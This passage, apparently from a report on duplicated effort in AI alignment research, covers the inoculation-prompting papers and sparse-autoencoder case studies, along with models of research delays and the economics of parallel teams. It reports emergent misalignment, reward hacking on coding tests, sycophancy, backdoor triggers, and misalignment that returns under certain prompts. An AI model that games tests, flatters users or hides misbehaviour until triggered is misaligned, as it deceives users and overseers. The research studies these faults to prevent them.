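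Tan's team first trained models on maths answers written in capitalised Spanish. A Qwen2.5 model trained with "You always respond in Spanish" in its system prompt gave capitalised English answers 75% of the time when the researchers replaced that line with a request to be concise. A model inoculated against capitals gave ordinary Spanish answers 96% of the time. Without inoculation, neither combination appeared more than 2% of the time. The 75% fell to 35% when the test prompt didn't include the request to be concise.

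The more important experiments concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one narrow bad thing, such as write insecure code, starts to express hostile views on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated this effect on three datasets, though the models still wrote insecure code.

With two of its four inoculation prompts, Wichers's team trained a model that solved more problems than it had before training, even though every solution in the training set was a cheat. In another test, the team trained a model on restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high rating. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to this misleading clue. Four of five prompts made a model trained on toxic Reddit replies less toxic than the team's baseline, which added a safety instruction only after training.

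Both teams found that small changes in wording could have large effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" reduced it much less. For Tan's team, calling the assistant "malicious" worked far better than calling it "evil".

Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues published a related paper, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025), within about a week. It covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. The model first answers a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and is then trained as if it had answered a prompt that permits misbehaviour. Azarbal, Gillioz, Wichers and Ebtekar worked on both this paper and Wichers's. Because the author lists overlap, the two papers count as one team's work, which leaves two independent teams rather than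 three.

### The late discovery of the overlap

According to a footnote in the joint announcement, a forum post also called *Inoculation prompting*, the groups learned of each other too late for merging the projects to make sense. They coordinated the name and the release instead. Wichers and colleagues report that Daniel Tan suggested the name when the teams discovered they were testing the same idea.

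This is strong evidence of duplicated effort because it comes from the people who did the work. The two papers have 18 authors between them and none in common. Both teams devised the method, showed that it worked, compared wordings, tried irrelevant prompts as a control and developed an explanation. The Matryoshka researchers could still merge their projects after posting, but here each team had already produced a full paper.

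The teams agreed on the release date, so it doesn't show how far apart their results were. Anyone compiling gaps from publication dates would record zero days and might mistake this for an unusually close race. One team may have been ready weeks earlier and waited, in which case the agreement delayed the first public result. Or the slower team may have hurried to finish. Neither paper gives the date of its main results, and the announcement doesn't give the date when the teams learned of each other.

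There is also a small doubt about the teams' independence. Samuel Marks of Anthropic advised Wichers's team and is an author of its paper, and Tan and colleagues thank him for feedback. Feedback given after the teams discovered the overlap would be a normal part of coordinating the release, but earlier feedback could have passed information between them. The acknowledgement is undated, but it's hard to see why the teams would say they discovered the overlap late if Marks had connected them at the start.

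### Earlier work that pointed to the method

The most direct common trigger was a control experiment in the paper on emergent misalignment that Betley, Tan and others published earlier in 2025. They trained a model on insecure code with prompts that asked for such code for educational purposes, and the model didn't become broadly misaligned. These were in effect inoculation prompts, though the researchers used them to show that the apparent intent behind the code mattered.

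Tan and colleagues later returned to that experiment and found that the "educational" models still wrote insecure code, and that the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" brought back some of the misalignment. Their own inoculated models behaved similarly. Tan had helped write the earlier paper, so his team was especially close to the work that prompted the method.

Preventative steering, which Chen and others had introduced that summer, was another trigger. It steers the model toward an unwanted trait during training and stops afterwards. Henry Sleight, who co-wrote that work, also advised Wichers's team. According to Tan and colleagues, Chen's team had found that a version using prompts could in principle prevent faults such as hallucination, so at least one other group had come close to the same method.

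### Conflicting results on mixed data

Having two teams mattered when readers asked what happens if only some of the training examples are bad. Real datasets usually mix good and bad examples, and labelling every one takes work.

Tan's team had tested this with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They used 6,000 examples of insecure code whose prompts contained a special string of characters, and 6,000 examples of secure code whose prompts did not. The general line about a malicious, evil assistant was much less effective here than on purely bad data. A line that described the assistant as malicious only "when an unusual token is in the user prompt" worked well. A team member predicted in the comments on the announcement that general prompts would do much worse on any dataset that was even slightly mixed.

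A member of Wichers's team replied that their results differed. They had trained Qwen-2-7B on solutions, half of them correct and half cheating, and every example included a prompt encouraging cheating. With every prompt they tried, the model was better at coding after training than before. A similar test on Mixtral also went well. The team member called the conflict "a good candidate for follow up experiments".

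Both results may be right. In the backdoor data, the special string marks every bad example, so a model can learn to misbehave whenever the string appears. The cheating solutions in the coding data have no such marker. The teams also used different models and measured different outcomes. But if only one team had worked on the method, its result would probably have become the standard advice on mixed data, and readers would have had no reason to doubt it.

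A reader in the comments doubted that a prompt asking for bad behaviour could be harmless when all the examples were good, since the model might learn to ignore instructions. Wichers's team had found no loss of task performance in that case. In response, they also measured how well the models followed instructions. This declined for the model trained on Reddit replies but not for the coding model.

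*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) addresses the problem by adding the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. The clean examples get a mix of neutral prompts, unrelated statements and prompts that negate the trait. This avoids the conflict but requires sorting the examples first.

### The replication of seven setups

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated and extended seven experimental setups based on the two papers. They argued that part of the benefit does not depend on the meaning of the added line. If every training example contains the same line, a model may learn to show the trained traits only when that line is present. Removing the line would then suppress the good traits along with the bad.

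They tested this with irrelevant lines such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", which also suppressed some of the traits in several setups. They then replaced the single inoculation prompt with many rephrasings, so that the model couldn't depend on one fixed text. When they trained a model to give playful answers in French and inoculated it against playfulness, the fixed prompt suppressed the French as well. Thousands of rephrasings brought back most of the French and only a little of the playfulness.

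The rephrasings also usually brought back more of the bad trait. On insecure code, they removed the benefit entirely. A prompt describing general misalignment failed there too, although Tan's team had found such a prompt very effective. The prompt that worked asked for exactly what the dataset taught. Riché and Warncke suspected that it left the model with nothing to learn, so it may have prevented all learning rather than blocked one trait.

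They concluded that inoculation is real but that part of the reported effect comes from this general dependence on the training prompt, though they couldn't determine how much. Their evidence is also limited, because they used weaker models than GPT-4.1 and only one training run per data point, and their attempt to repeat the test-cheating experiment was inconclusive. With capitalised Spanish, irrelevant lines strengthened the traits on new questions instead of suppressing them.

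Both 2025 teams had partly guarded against this objection by trying irrelevant prompts, which they found much less effective. But both had judged success mainly by testing without the training prompt, so their agreement couldn't rule the problem out. Riché and Warncke, who raised the objection, both co-wrote Tan's paper, so the criticism didn't come from a third team.

### Other replies in 2026

The strongest defence of the method is *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, which tested three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment from about 7% of answers to 0.2–0.3% and did better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. If the models had only learned to misbehave whenever they saw that prompt, the protection should have disappeared.

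Other results support the worry that inoculation hides a behaviour rather than preventing it. Tan and colleagues had already reported that some test prompts could bring misalignment back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same for GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with Tan's prompt, including when the system prompt was harmless. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to revive the behaviour if it puts the model in an internal state close to the one produced by the inoculated training prompts. That evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

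The result from one of Wichers's four settings has held up less well than the others. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the maths test so that models couldn't succeed through shortcuts. Inoculated models rarely both rejected the user's false claim and gave the correct answer. Training a model to agree less often is evidently easier than training it to correct people.

Training details may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Tan's team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which computes the loss only on the assistant's words. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) also computed it on the prompts and found that inoculation then suppressed accompanying traits more strongly. Mallen, one of Wichers's coauthors, has pointed to another unresolved difference. His team needed quite specific prompts for fine-tuning on fixed examples, whereas Anthropic found that general ones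 work well in reinforcement learning on a model's own answers.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes a successor to the method, partly because the prompts often fail to bring out the unwanted trait. This may be because models refuse harmful requests. Tan and colleagues have published *Inoculation Prompting* at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. The preprint's title claimed that eliciting traits during training "can suppress them at test-time", but the conference version's title claims only that it "can reduce trait expression".

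## How much later a single team would have published

The two inoculation-prompting teams agreed on a release date, so the date doesn't show how much later the technique would have appeared if only one team had worked on it. In the other four cases the teams mostly chose their own dates, which allows a rough estimate. The estimate depends heavily on what "only one team" means. If one team in a typical case had dropped out, the result would have appeared a few days to a few weeks later, but it could have appeared many months later if the whole field had consisted of one team.

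### Three meanings of "a single team"

Suppose three teams publish the same result on days 0, 20 and 70. Without the first team, readers would have waited until day 20. This 20-day gap between the first two publications is the runner-up delay, and it measures how much sooner readers got the result because of the first team.

A funder who has to choose among the three teams beforehand can't know which will be fastest. If the funder picks one at random and the other two do something else, the result appears on day 0, 20 or 70 with equal probability, or on day 30 on average. This is the lone-team delay. For $n$ teams that publish at times $t_1 \le t_2 \le \dots \le t_n$, it is

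$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(t_i - t_1\right).$$

With two teams, the funder is equally likely to fund the faster one and lose no time or fund the slower one and lose the whole gap, so the lone-team delay is half the gap. With three or more teams, the lone-team delay can be longer than the runner-up delay, as it is here, because the funder may fund the slowest team.

Both delay estimates assume that every other question gets as much attention as before. In a much smaller field, the one remaining team would also have to choose among questions, and it might not get to this one for a year. This wait, the queue delay, can't be estimated from the publication dates of a single result, so it requires a separate model.

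People who disagree about duplicated work may have different delays in mind. The reader who wrote in 2023 that "no one team is critical" was talking about the runner-up delay. That claim can be true even if halving the number of teams would delay most results by months.

### The delays in the five cases

| Case | Publication dates | Runner-up delay | Lone-team delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders for language models | Mid-September and 4 October 2023 | About 19 days | About 10 days |
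| The same, counting the first team's forum post | 17 July and 4 October 2023 | 79 days | About 40 days |
| Matryoshka sparse autoencoders | December 2024, about a week apart | About 7 days | 3 or 4 days |
| Negative results on sparse autoencoders | 28 January, 23 February and 26 March 2025 | 26 days | About 28 days |
| Criticisms of contrast-consistent search (CCS) | Mid-March, 30 June and December 2023 | About 110 days | About 130 days |
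| Inoculation prompting | Early October 2025, same day by agreement | Unknown | Unknown |

For the 2023 pair, the choice of starting date matters far more than uncertainty about the exact day. Anthropic's web page for Bricken and colleagues gives the date as 5 October, one day after the date on the paper itself, which barely changes the delays. Counting from the July forum post instead of the September preprint makes both delays four times as long, but it compares one team's early post with the other's finished paper. Anthropic's researchers may also have had convincing results well before October, and if they had posted as early as the other team, the gap might have been much shorter than 79 days. Comparing the September preprint with the October paper is fairer, so 19 days is the better figure.

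The three dates in early 2025 give delays of 0, 26 and 57 days, an average of about 28. This average counts the three teams as separate, but the February and March projects shared two senior researchers. If those two projects count as one team that published on 23 February, the average falls to 13 days.

These figures apply only to the teams' shared finding about linear probes. Without AxBench, the conclusion about steering would also have come later, but no other team's publication date shows by how much.

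The CCS critics reached different conclusions, so their row measures the time to some substantial criticism rather than to one result. Even for that purpose, 110 days is too long, because Emmons pointed out in May, about two months after Roger's post, that a simpler method did almost as well. Only Farquhar and colleagues published a proof that arbitrary features satisfy the loss, so there is no second publication from which to calculate a delay.

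The same problem affects every result that only one team published. A team's absence may delay a result most when nobody else is close to it, but in those cases there is no second publication date to measure the delay by.

### Half the gap as an average

In the worked example of risky projects at the start, each team has an even chance of finishing in 26 or 52 weeks, and a second team brings the result forward by 6.5 weeks on average. Both teams finish together in half of all runs and 26 weeks apart in the other half, so the average gap is 13 weeks, and the average gain is half of that.

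The two figures match because the lone-team delay is the average of the teams' finishing times minus the earliest one. Over many runs, the average is how long a single team would need, and the earliest is how long readers wait when all the teams compete. The difference is the time the extra teams save.

Half the gap is therefore the right estimate of the average time a second team saves, if neither team reacts to the other and somebody records every pair, including those with long gaps. For a single pair, the estimate can be badly wrong. In the worked example, the second team saves either 0 or 13 weeks, but the estimate is 6.5.

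This report's five cases are too few to average, and they were noticed partly because their results came out close together. A model of when teams finish gives some idea of what the pairs that went unnoticed might look like.

### A race decided by luck

Suppose a team can answer a question only through a lucky break. Each team has the same small chance of success, $r$, on any given day, however long it has been working. The time a team needs then follows an exponential distribution. The chance of still having no answer after $t$ days is $e^{-rt}$, and the average time is $1/r$.

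If $n$ teams start together, the chance that all of them are still working after $t$ days is $e^{-nrt}$, so the first result takes $1/(nr)$ days on average. Earlier effort doesn't improve the other $n-1$ teams' chances, so the next result takes another $1/((n-1)r)$ days on average.

The average wait between the first and second results is always longer than the average wait for the first, because fewer teams are left. Suppose one team would need 12 months on average. Two teams would produce the first result after 6 months on average, and the second result 12 months after that. Adding the second team therefore brings the first result forward by 6 months, half the average gap between the two results.

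If the race began with the interim report of 13 December 2022, the September 2023 preprint came about 276 days later, and Anthropic's paper followed about 19 days after that. The gap between the two papers was roughly a fifteenth of the wait for the first. In a two-team race decided purely by luck, the gap would on average be twice as long as the wait.

The chance of such a small ratio is easy to work out. For a wait of $w$ days, the chance that the gap is no longer than $xw$ is $1 - e^{-(n-1)rxw}$. Averaging over all possible waits gives

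$$P = \frac{(n-1)\,x}{n + (n-1)\,x}.$$

The rate $r$ cancels, so the probability doesn't depend on how hard the question was. With $x = 19/276$, the probability is about 3% for two teams. It rises with the number of teams but never exceeds $x/(1+x)$, or about 6%.

The upper limit is useful because nobody knows how many teams were working on the problem. According to *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, Adam Shai had also repeated the artificial-data experiment by June 2023. He could have gone on to try the method on a language model, and others may have tried without telling anyone.

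The result is more sensitive to the dates:

| Start of the race | First result | Wait | Gap | Probability with two teams | Highest probability with any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, December 2022 | Preprint, September 2023 | 276 days | 19 days | 3% | 6% |
| Interim report, December 2022 | Forum post, July 2023 | 216 days | 79 days | 15% | 27% |
| OpenAI's automated score, May 2023 | Preprint, September 2023 | About 130 days | 19 days | 7% | 13% |

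The last row covers the case where teams made little progress until they had a convenient way to score their latents. Pure luck doesn't look likely in either of the alternative rows, but the July date leaves it possible.

The Matryoshka pair gives a similar result. The first post came out about three months after the paper on feature absorption, and the gap between the pair was about a week. If the timing were pure luck, the gap would be that small relative to the three months about 4% of the time with two teams, and at most 7% of the time with more.

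The length of the delay depends largely on whether luck decided the 2023 race. If it did, and 276 days was a typical wait for the first of two teams to publish, a single team would have needed about 552 days. The second team would have saved nine months on average, and the short gap between the teams would have been due to chance. If the gap was short because the teams needed similar amounts of time, the second team saved far less.

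### A common trigger and similar working times

The dates fit better if both teams needed about the same amount of time. Both started from the same artificial-data experiment and had much the same work to do: training dictionaries, finding a way to judge them, testing whether the language model used the latents, and writing up the results. Some of this takes time, such as preparing the online display of the latents from 90 dictionaries that came with Anthropic's paper.

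The project's bad luck was spread over many steps. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods of dictionary learning before settling on sparse autoencoders. They also spent "quite some time" looking for a simple measure of whether an autoencoder was working, and never found a satisfactory one. When a project has many steps, quick ones tend to offset slow ones, so the total time is easier to predict than the time to a single lucky discovery.

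If the teams' working times follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the average gap between two teams is $2s/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $1.13s$. Having a second team brings the first paper forward by half that gap on average, or about $0.56s$. If 19 days was a typical gap, $s$ was about 17 days and the second team brought the first paper forward by about 10 days.

One short gap isn't enough to show that $s$ was so small, though. Suppose a project has 25 equal stages and takes 300 days on average, and each stage is as unpredictable, relative to its length, as the lucky break. The standard deviation of the total is then $300/\sqrt{25} = 60$ days, and two such teams would finish within 19 days of each other about 18% of the time. Having the second team would bring the first result forward by about 34 days on average. With a standard deviation of 100 days, the chance of a gap that short is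 still about 11%, and the average saving is about 56 days.

The 2023 dates are therefore reasonably compatible with a saving of anywhere from ten days to two months, which is small compared with the nine months the work took. A saving of this size also fits the history of that case, in which the two teams ran into different obstacles, as long as no obstacle was large compared with the whole project.

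None of this is a formal test. The report includes the 2023 pair partly because its gap was short, so it's expected to look unlikely under a model that predicts long gaps. Contact between the teams could also have brought the two dates closer together, since members of each team commented on the other's drafts. The calculation does show that the dates can be explained without a race.

### One team with a queue of questions

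The queue delay depends on the size of the field rather than the number of teams on one question. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a field has five open questions and each takes a team four months. Five teams working on one question each would answer them all in four months. A single team taking the questions in random order would answer them after 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, so any particular answer would arrive after 12 months on average, eight months later than with five teams. For $q$ questions of length $L$, the single team's average is $L(q+1)/2$.

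The numbers in early 2025 may have been similar. Kantamneni and Engels needed four to five months to reach their conclusion about probing. If the steering and harmful-intent tests took equally long, one team doing all three projects in random order would have finished any given project after nine months on average, and the last after more than thirteen. The durations of the other two projects are unknown, so this too is only an illustration.

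A second team shortens the queue only if it takes different questions. Two teams that divide the five invented questions finish two after four months, two after eight and one after twelve, for an average of 7.2 months. If both teams work on every question, the average stays close to 12 months, apart from any time saved when one of them is lucky. The queue delay is therefore a good reason to add researchers, but not to put two teams on the same question.

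The sparse coding team had the earliest start, but other work came first, and people with more time for the question made the finding. In *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, Sharkey (2023) presented the team's slides on 30 April, 138 days after the interim report, and described the update as "very small and scrappy". The team had trained a tiny six-layer language model with 16 numbers per token. Sharkey wrote that the team hadn't had much time for the project since December.

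Anthropic also had other projects waiting. Its researchers had been trying to build models without superposition too, and they might have stayed with that approach longer if no one else had been interested in the problem.

The field was also smaller than the number of papers suggests. *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* thanks four people for comments, including Bricken and Noa Nabeshima. Nabeshima wrote the first Matryoshka post two years later. Neel Nanda worked on the other Matryoshka project and on two of the three negative results. Researchers like these already have to divide their time among questions.

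An average of eight extra months is probably too long for the questions in these five cases, even if the invented numbers are about right. Researchers start with the questions that seem most important or most feasible, and a question that attracts two or three teams at once is likely to be near the top of a lone team's list too. A lone team would have reached the less popular questions last, and those rarely produce multiples.

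### What distorts the dates

All of these estimates take the published dates at face value. There are at least five reasons not to, some of which would raise the estimates and others lower them.

**Scooped teams that never publish.** In early March 2024 a researcher posted results from training a sparse autoencoder on a language model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes can read the board state from this model's activations, so researchers can check what an autoencoder misses. The probes accurately identified 180 facts of the form "this square is empty" or "this square has an enemy piece", but only 9 of the autoencoder's 1,024 latents matched one of them. The number rose to 33 after readers suggested untied weights and earlier layers.

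A member of another team replied that they had found extremely similar results and, after seeing the post, no longer thought they needed to write them up. That team had used a version of the Othello model from earlier research, while the post's author had trained a new one. The new model predicted illegal moves about 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original, and a reader had already raised concerns about its quality. Publishing the other team's results would have helped to answer those concerns.

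Another researcher was preparing a write-up, and an academic group had released related work the month before. The author was surprised at how many people had been trying something similar. Someone who counted only full write-ups of this experiment could easily record it as the work of a single team.

Missing teams distort the two delays differently. Suppose three teams would finish on days 0, 10 and 100. If the day-10 team gives up after it sees the first result, the recorded runner-up delay is 100 days instead of 10. If the day-100 team gives up, the recorded lone-team delay is 5 days instead of 37. Teams far behind have the most reason to give up, so the lone-team delays in the table are more likely to be too short than too long.

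Nabeshima's post, *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, may have led the second Matryoshka team to publish sooner than it had planned. Bussmann commented under the post that his results would follow "some time next week", and they did. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* is based on a single trained Matryoshka autoencoder and leaves some confusing probing results unexplained, so the team might otherwise have worked on it for longer. However, Bussmann may already have planned to publish that week.

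If the team would otherwise have taken six weeks, the runner-up delay was six weeks rather than one, and the lone-team delay was three weeks rather than three or four days. The team is unlikely to have needed much more than six weeks, since Bussmann already had results on Gemma-2-2B when he commented.

Neither delay captures how much fear of a rival speeds up the first team, an effect that researchers have measured in other sciences.

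Because the teams coordinated their release, the zero gap between the inoculation-prompting papers could mislead in either direction. If one team waited three weeks for the other, the wait delayed the result, but the runner-up delay can't show this because it is never negative. If the slower team hurried to meet the shared date, it would otherwise have published later, and the zero gap hides that delay.

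Anthropic's paper cites the earlier work by Cunningham and colleagues. If that work encouraged Anthropic's researchers to continue, the delay without it might have been longer than 19 days.

Knowing about earlier work can also lengthen the gap between papers, because a team that sees the simple version of its result already published may spend months on a stronger one. If Farquhar and colleagues had not known the earlier criticisms of CCS, they might have published a simpler one well before December 2023.

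This problem is less likely to affect the 26-day gap between AxBench and the February paper on probing, because Kantamneni and colleagues didn't count AxBench among the earlier negative results they knew of. The March date is more doubtful because that project overlapped with the February one.

Probably the most serious distortion is that people notice clusters of discoveries because they appear close together. Readers remarked on the Matryoshka posts because they came out a week apart under the same name. If the second had followed eighteen months later, most people would have called it a replication or an unnecessary repeat, if it had been finished at all.

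The race of pure luck shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 questions each attract two teams, and a single team would need 552 days on average. In about five of the races, the teams finish within 30 days of each other, with an average gap of about 15 days, and only those five become known as simultaneous discoveries. Someone who saw only those five pairs would conclude that a second team saves about a week, but across all 100 questions it saves an average of nine months.

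## What the additional teams cost and what they added

Judging a second team only by the time it saves overlooks its other contributions. Across the five cases, seven main projects followed the first project in their case or, with inoculation prompting, appeared alongside it. Some of their work repeated an experiment, some reached the same finding in a new setting, and some corrected or conflicted with an earlier finding.

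| Additional project | Main contribution | Smaller overlaps and disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Same finding, in an MLP layer | Disagreed with the first team about tied weights |
| Bussmann, Leask and Nanda | Same finding, in Gemma-2-2B | Designed and coded the same loss |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Same finding, on 113 probing tasks | Overturned two earlier favourable results |
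| Smith and colleagues | Same finding, on harmful requests | Also tested probes on unfamiliar data |
| Levinstein and Herrmann | Correction, from a case where CCS failed | None that matters here |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Correction, from a proof and new experiments | Compared CCS with a simpler method, as Emmons had |
| Wichers and colleagues | Same finding, on cheating and three other faults | Ran a similar control; got a conflicting result on mixed data |

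Five of the seven projects mainly confirmed a finding in a new setting, two mainly made corrections, and none was mainly a repetition. Sorting them takes some judgement. For instance, Levinstein and Herrmann also used a new language model, and the results that Kantamneni's team overturned were not from AxBench. But five of the seven contained at least some correction or disagreement, more than one would expect if later teams only repeated the first team's work.

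The clearest repetition came before any of these seven papers, when Trenton Bricken, Adam Shai and members of Cunningham's team each repeated the artificial-data experiment on sparse autoencoders. The experiment took few resources to run.

The labour is harder to add up because the teams didn't publish their hours. The duplicated part of the Matryoshka work probably took one person a few weeks. Inoculation prompting took more labour because two teams each completed a full paper. In both cases, the real loss is whatever those researchers would have done instead, and nobody knows what that would have been.

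### Whether a discovery matters if someone else was close

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued that a discovery probably had little counterfactual impact if someone else would have made it shortly afterwards. He therefore thinks researchers who want to make a large difference should learn from discoveries that nobody else was close to making. He asked readers of a forum for examples and offered a few of his own. One was Shannon's information theory, because the closest earlier work he knew of was 20 years older and lacked its main ideas. Another was penicillin, because people had noticed the antibiotic effects of mould 30 years before anyone investigated it as a medicine.

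Wentworth's argument concerns the runner-up delay, which was short for the teams that published within weeks of each other. By this standard, none of them made much difference to when the field learned the result.

One reply was that singletons are hard to verify. Shannon and Einstein may have had rivals who were close behind but never published because they heard about the result first. Another reader quoted Einstein's own opinion that special relativity, one of Wentworth's examples, was "ripe for discovery in 1905". The best evidence for a singleton is a long period in which nobody else notices or repeats the discovery, as happened with Mendel's laws of inheritance. But several scientists rediscovered those laws decades later, so Mendel's priority doesn't seem to have changed much either. A discovery far ahead of its time can have little impact because nobody uses it.

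Another reply was that small gains can last. Suppose a field makes one important discovery a year, each discovery is worth \$1 billion a year, and each depends on the one before. If someone makes the 2025 discovery in 2024, every later discovery also comes a year early, and the world is \$1 billion better off every year from then on.

The same reasoning applies to much shorter delays. Suppose each step in a line of research takes nine months and a second team saves ten days, the low estimate for the 2023 papers. After ten steps the field is 100 days ahead, which is worth having but requires a second team at every step. The savings also add up only if each step depends on the one before, and much of the research in the five cases didn't. For example, Nabeshima's and Bussmann's projects both started from the absorption paper, and Kantamneni's team could have tested probes without either project.

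More importantly, Wentworth's argument omits the value of further evidence by treating a discovery as complete once somebody has published it. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, by contrast, valued the overlap with Nabeshima as a natural replication. *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero 2017) reports that in one large project, only about 39% of published psychology findings held up when other researchers repeated the experiments. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen could reproduce only 11% of 53 landmark studies in early-stage cancer research. Other researchers had cited the studies that failed to replicate about as often as those that replicated, so citation counts didn't indicate which findings were sound.

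Those rates don't carry over directly to alignment, where repeating an experiment often just means running code. But alignment researchers have also published wrong conclusions. In late 2024, two teams reported that sparse autoencoders improved probing, but most of the apparent benefit disappeared in comparisons with stronger baselines.

### What agreement is worth when teams are not independent

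Several teams' agreement is worth less if they are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose $n$ teams estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance $s^2$, and the correlation between any two teams' errors is $c$. The error in their average then has variance

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)c\bigr].$$

With $m$ fully independent teams, the variance would be $s^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of teams:

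$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}.$$

Three teams with a correlation of $c=0.5$ are equivalent to $3/(1+2\times0.5)=1.5$ independent teams, so the second and third together add only as much evidence as half an independent team. Adding more teams of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/c$, which is 2 here. A hundred such teams would be equivalent to slightly less than two independent ones.

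The effect on a yes-or-no verdict can be larger than this suggests. Suppose a method is useless, but each of three teams has a 20% chance of wrongly endorsing it. If the teams are independent, all three endorse it 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that in half of all cases they rely on the same dataset or tool, so they are either all right or all wrong. The correlation between their errors is then 0.5, and all three endorse the method 10.4% of the time. A reader who assumed the teams were independent would underestimate the chance of this mistake by a factor of 13.

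Nobody has measured $c$ for alignment teams. For the three projects that judged sparse autoencoders in 2025, one might guess 0.7 between the February and March projects, which shared two senior researchers, and 0.2 between AxBench and each of the other two. The average is about 0.37, so the three projects would count as about 1.7 independent teams. Other reasonable guesses would also give a number well below three.

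The mistakes two teams might have in common depend on what they share. If they share authors, they may choose the same baselines and interpret an unclear result the same way. If they use the same language model, their finding may be true only of that model. A shared benchmark or set of dictionaries can contain a flaw that neither team would notice. Romero makes the general point that a second laboratory with the same badly calibrated instrument will reproduce a false result.

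He also discusses an extreme case of agreement within one laboratory. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, that seemed to show extrasensory perception. In one, people were better at remembering words they practised only after the test. Reviewers found no obvious flaw by the field's standards, but most researchers didn't believe the result. Nine experiments by one author can all contain the same error, so critics wanted other people to repeat them.

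Complete separation also has a drawback. The two inoculation-prompting teams used different models, data and measures, which made their agreement more convincing. But when they disagreed about mixed data, nobody could tell which of these differences was responsible. If two teams run one experiment in common and keep the rest separate, they can make disagreements easier to explain while keeping some of the added confidence when they agree.

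### Why competing teams choose similar approaches

If independent errors are valuable, teams should try different approaches to a question. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, explain why rivals tend not to. In their model, two research teams each choose a project. Similar projects are more likely to succeed or fail together, and unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the team that produces it takes the whole reward.

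In a simplified example with invented numbers, a popular approach works with probability 0.4 and a less popular one works with probability 0.2, independently of the first. If two teams both use the popular approach, they succeed or fail together and split the credit.

| | Both use the popular approach | Second team switches |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody succeeds | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| First team's expected credit | 0.20 | 0.36 |
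| Second team's expected credit | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Society would benefit if the second team switched, because a second approach might work when the popular one fails. But the team stays with the popular approach because switching would lower its expected credit and raise its rival's. The rival would no longer have to share credit for every success.

Dasgupta and Maskin prove that the bias toward similar projects holds under fairly broad conditions, including a version in which every project either succeeds or fails. They don't treat every multiple as waste, because when outcomes are uncertain, society usually gains from parallel projects, and some of those will succeed together. But they tentatively conclude that there are too many multiples on average. They also note that historians record duplicated successes but seldom duplicated failures, so known multiples understate how much work researchers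 repeat.

Philosophers have asked whether the desire for credit makes this better or worse. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. X-ray crystallography is more likely to work than building models by guesswork, so every rational chemist chooses it, and the problem remains unsolved. The community would have done better to put some of the chemists on the less promising method.

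In one version of his model, $n$ researchers make method $i$ succeed with probability $p_i(1-e^{-kn})$. Here $p_i$ is the method's chance with unlimited labour, and $k$ measures how quickly extra people help. If there are $N$ researchers and only one of the methods can work, the best number to put on the first method is

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}.$$

With ten researchers, $p_1=0.6$, $p_2=0.3$ and $k=0.3$, the formula assigns about six to the better method and four to the other. The chance of success is then 71%, compared with 57% if all ten choose the better method. With only two researchers, the formula assigns more than two to the better method, so both should work on it. A very small field can therefore be right to concentrate on one method, even though its teams will seem to be duplicating each other's work.

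Ambition can help to spread researchers across methods. In Kitcher's account, which Romero summarises, scientists who care about credit as well as truth avoid crowded methods because they would have to share the reward with more people. If the researchers using the successful method share the credit equally, eight of the ten settle on one method and two on the other. Their chance of success is then 68%, close to the best possible 71%.

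Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends the rule that only the first discoverer gets credit. He argues that it divides resources among research programmes in the way that most benefits society. As Romero explains the argument, Strevens compares this rule with one that rewards every programme according to its expected contribution. The priority rule draws more scientists to the most promising programme, which Strevens considers more efficient because a second discovery adds nothing.

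Strevens therefore agrees with Dasgupta and Maskin that competition for priority encourages concentration, but they compare it with different alternatives. The priority rule could be better than another way of giving credit and still produce more concentration than an ideal planner would want.

The conclusion also depends on details of the models. According to Michael Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, he and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models qualitatively changed how the models behaved. They doubt that the models can support the claim that the priority rule divides labour best. Romero objects to the premise that the winner contributes everything, because it is true only if the winner's finding is sound.

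### Crowded questions and undisclosed dead ends

Teams also have to choose which question to work on. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, start with two researchers and two problems of value $z_H$ and $z_L$, where $z_H$ is larger. One researcher solves a problem with probability $p$, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability $q$, which is more than $p$ but less than $2p$. Society should put both on the more valuable problem only if the second researcher adds enough there:

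$$(q-p)\,z_H \ge p\,z_L.$$

The researchers, however, each expect half of the reward, so both choose the valuable problem whenever

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q\,z_H \ge p\,z_L.$$

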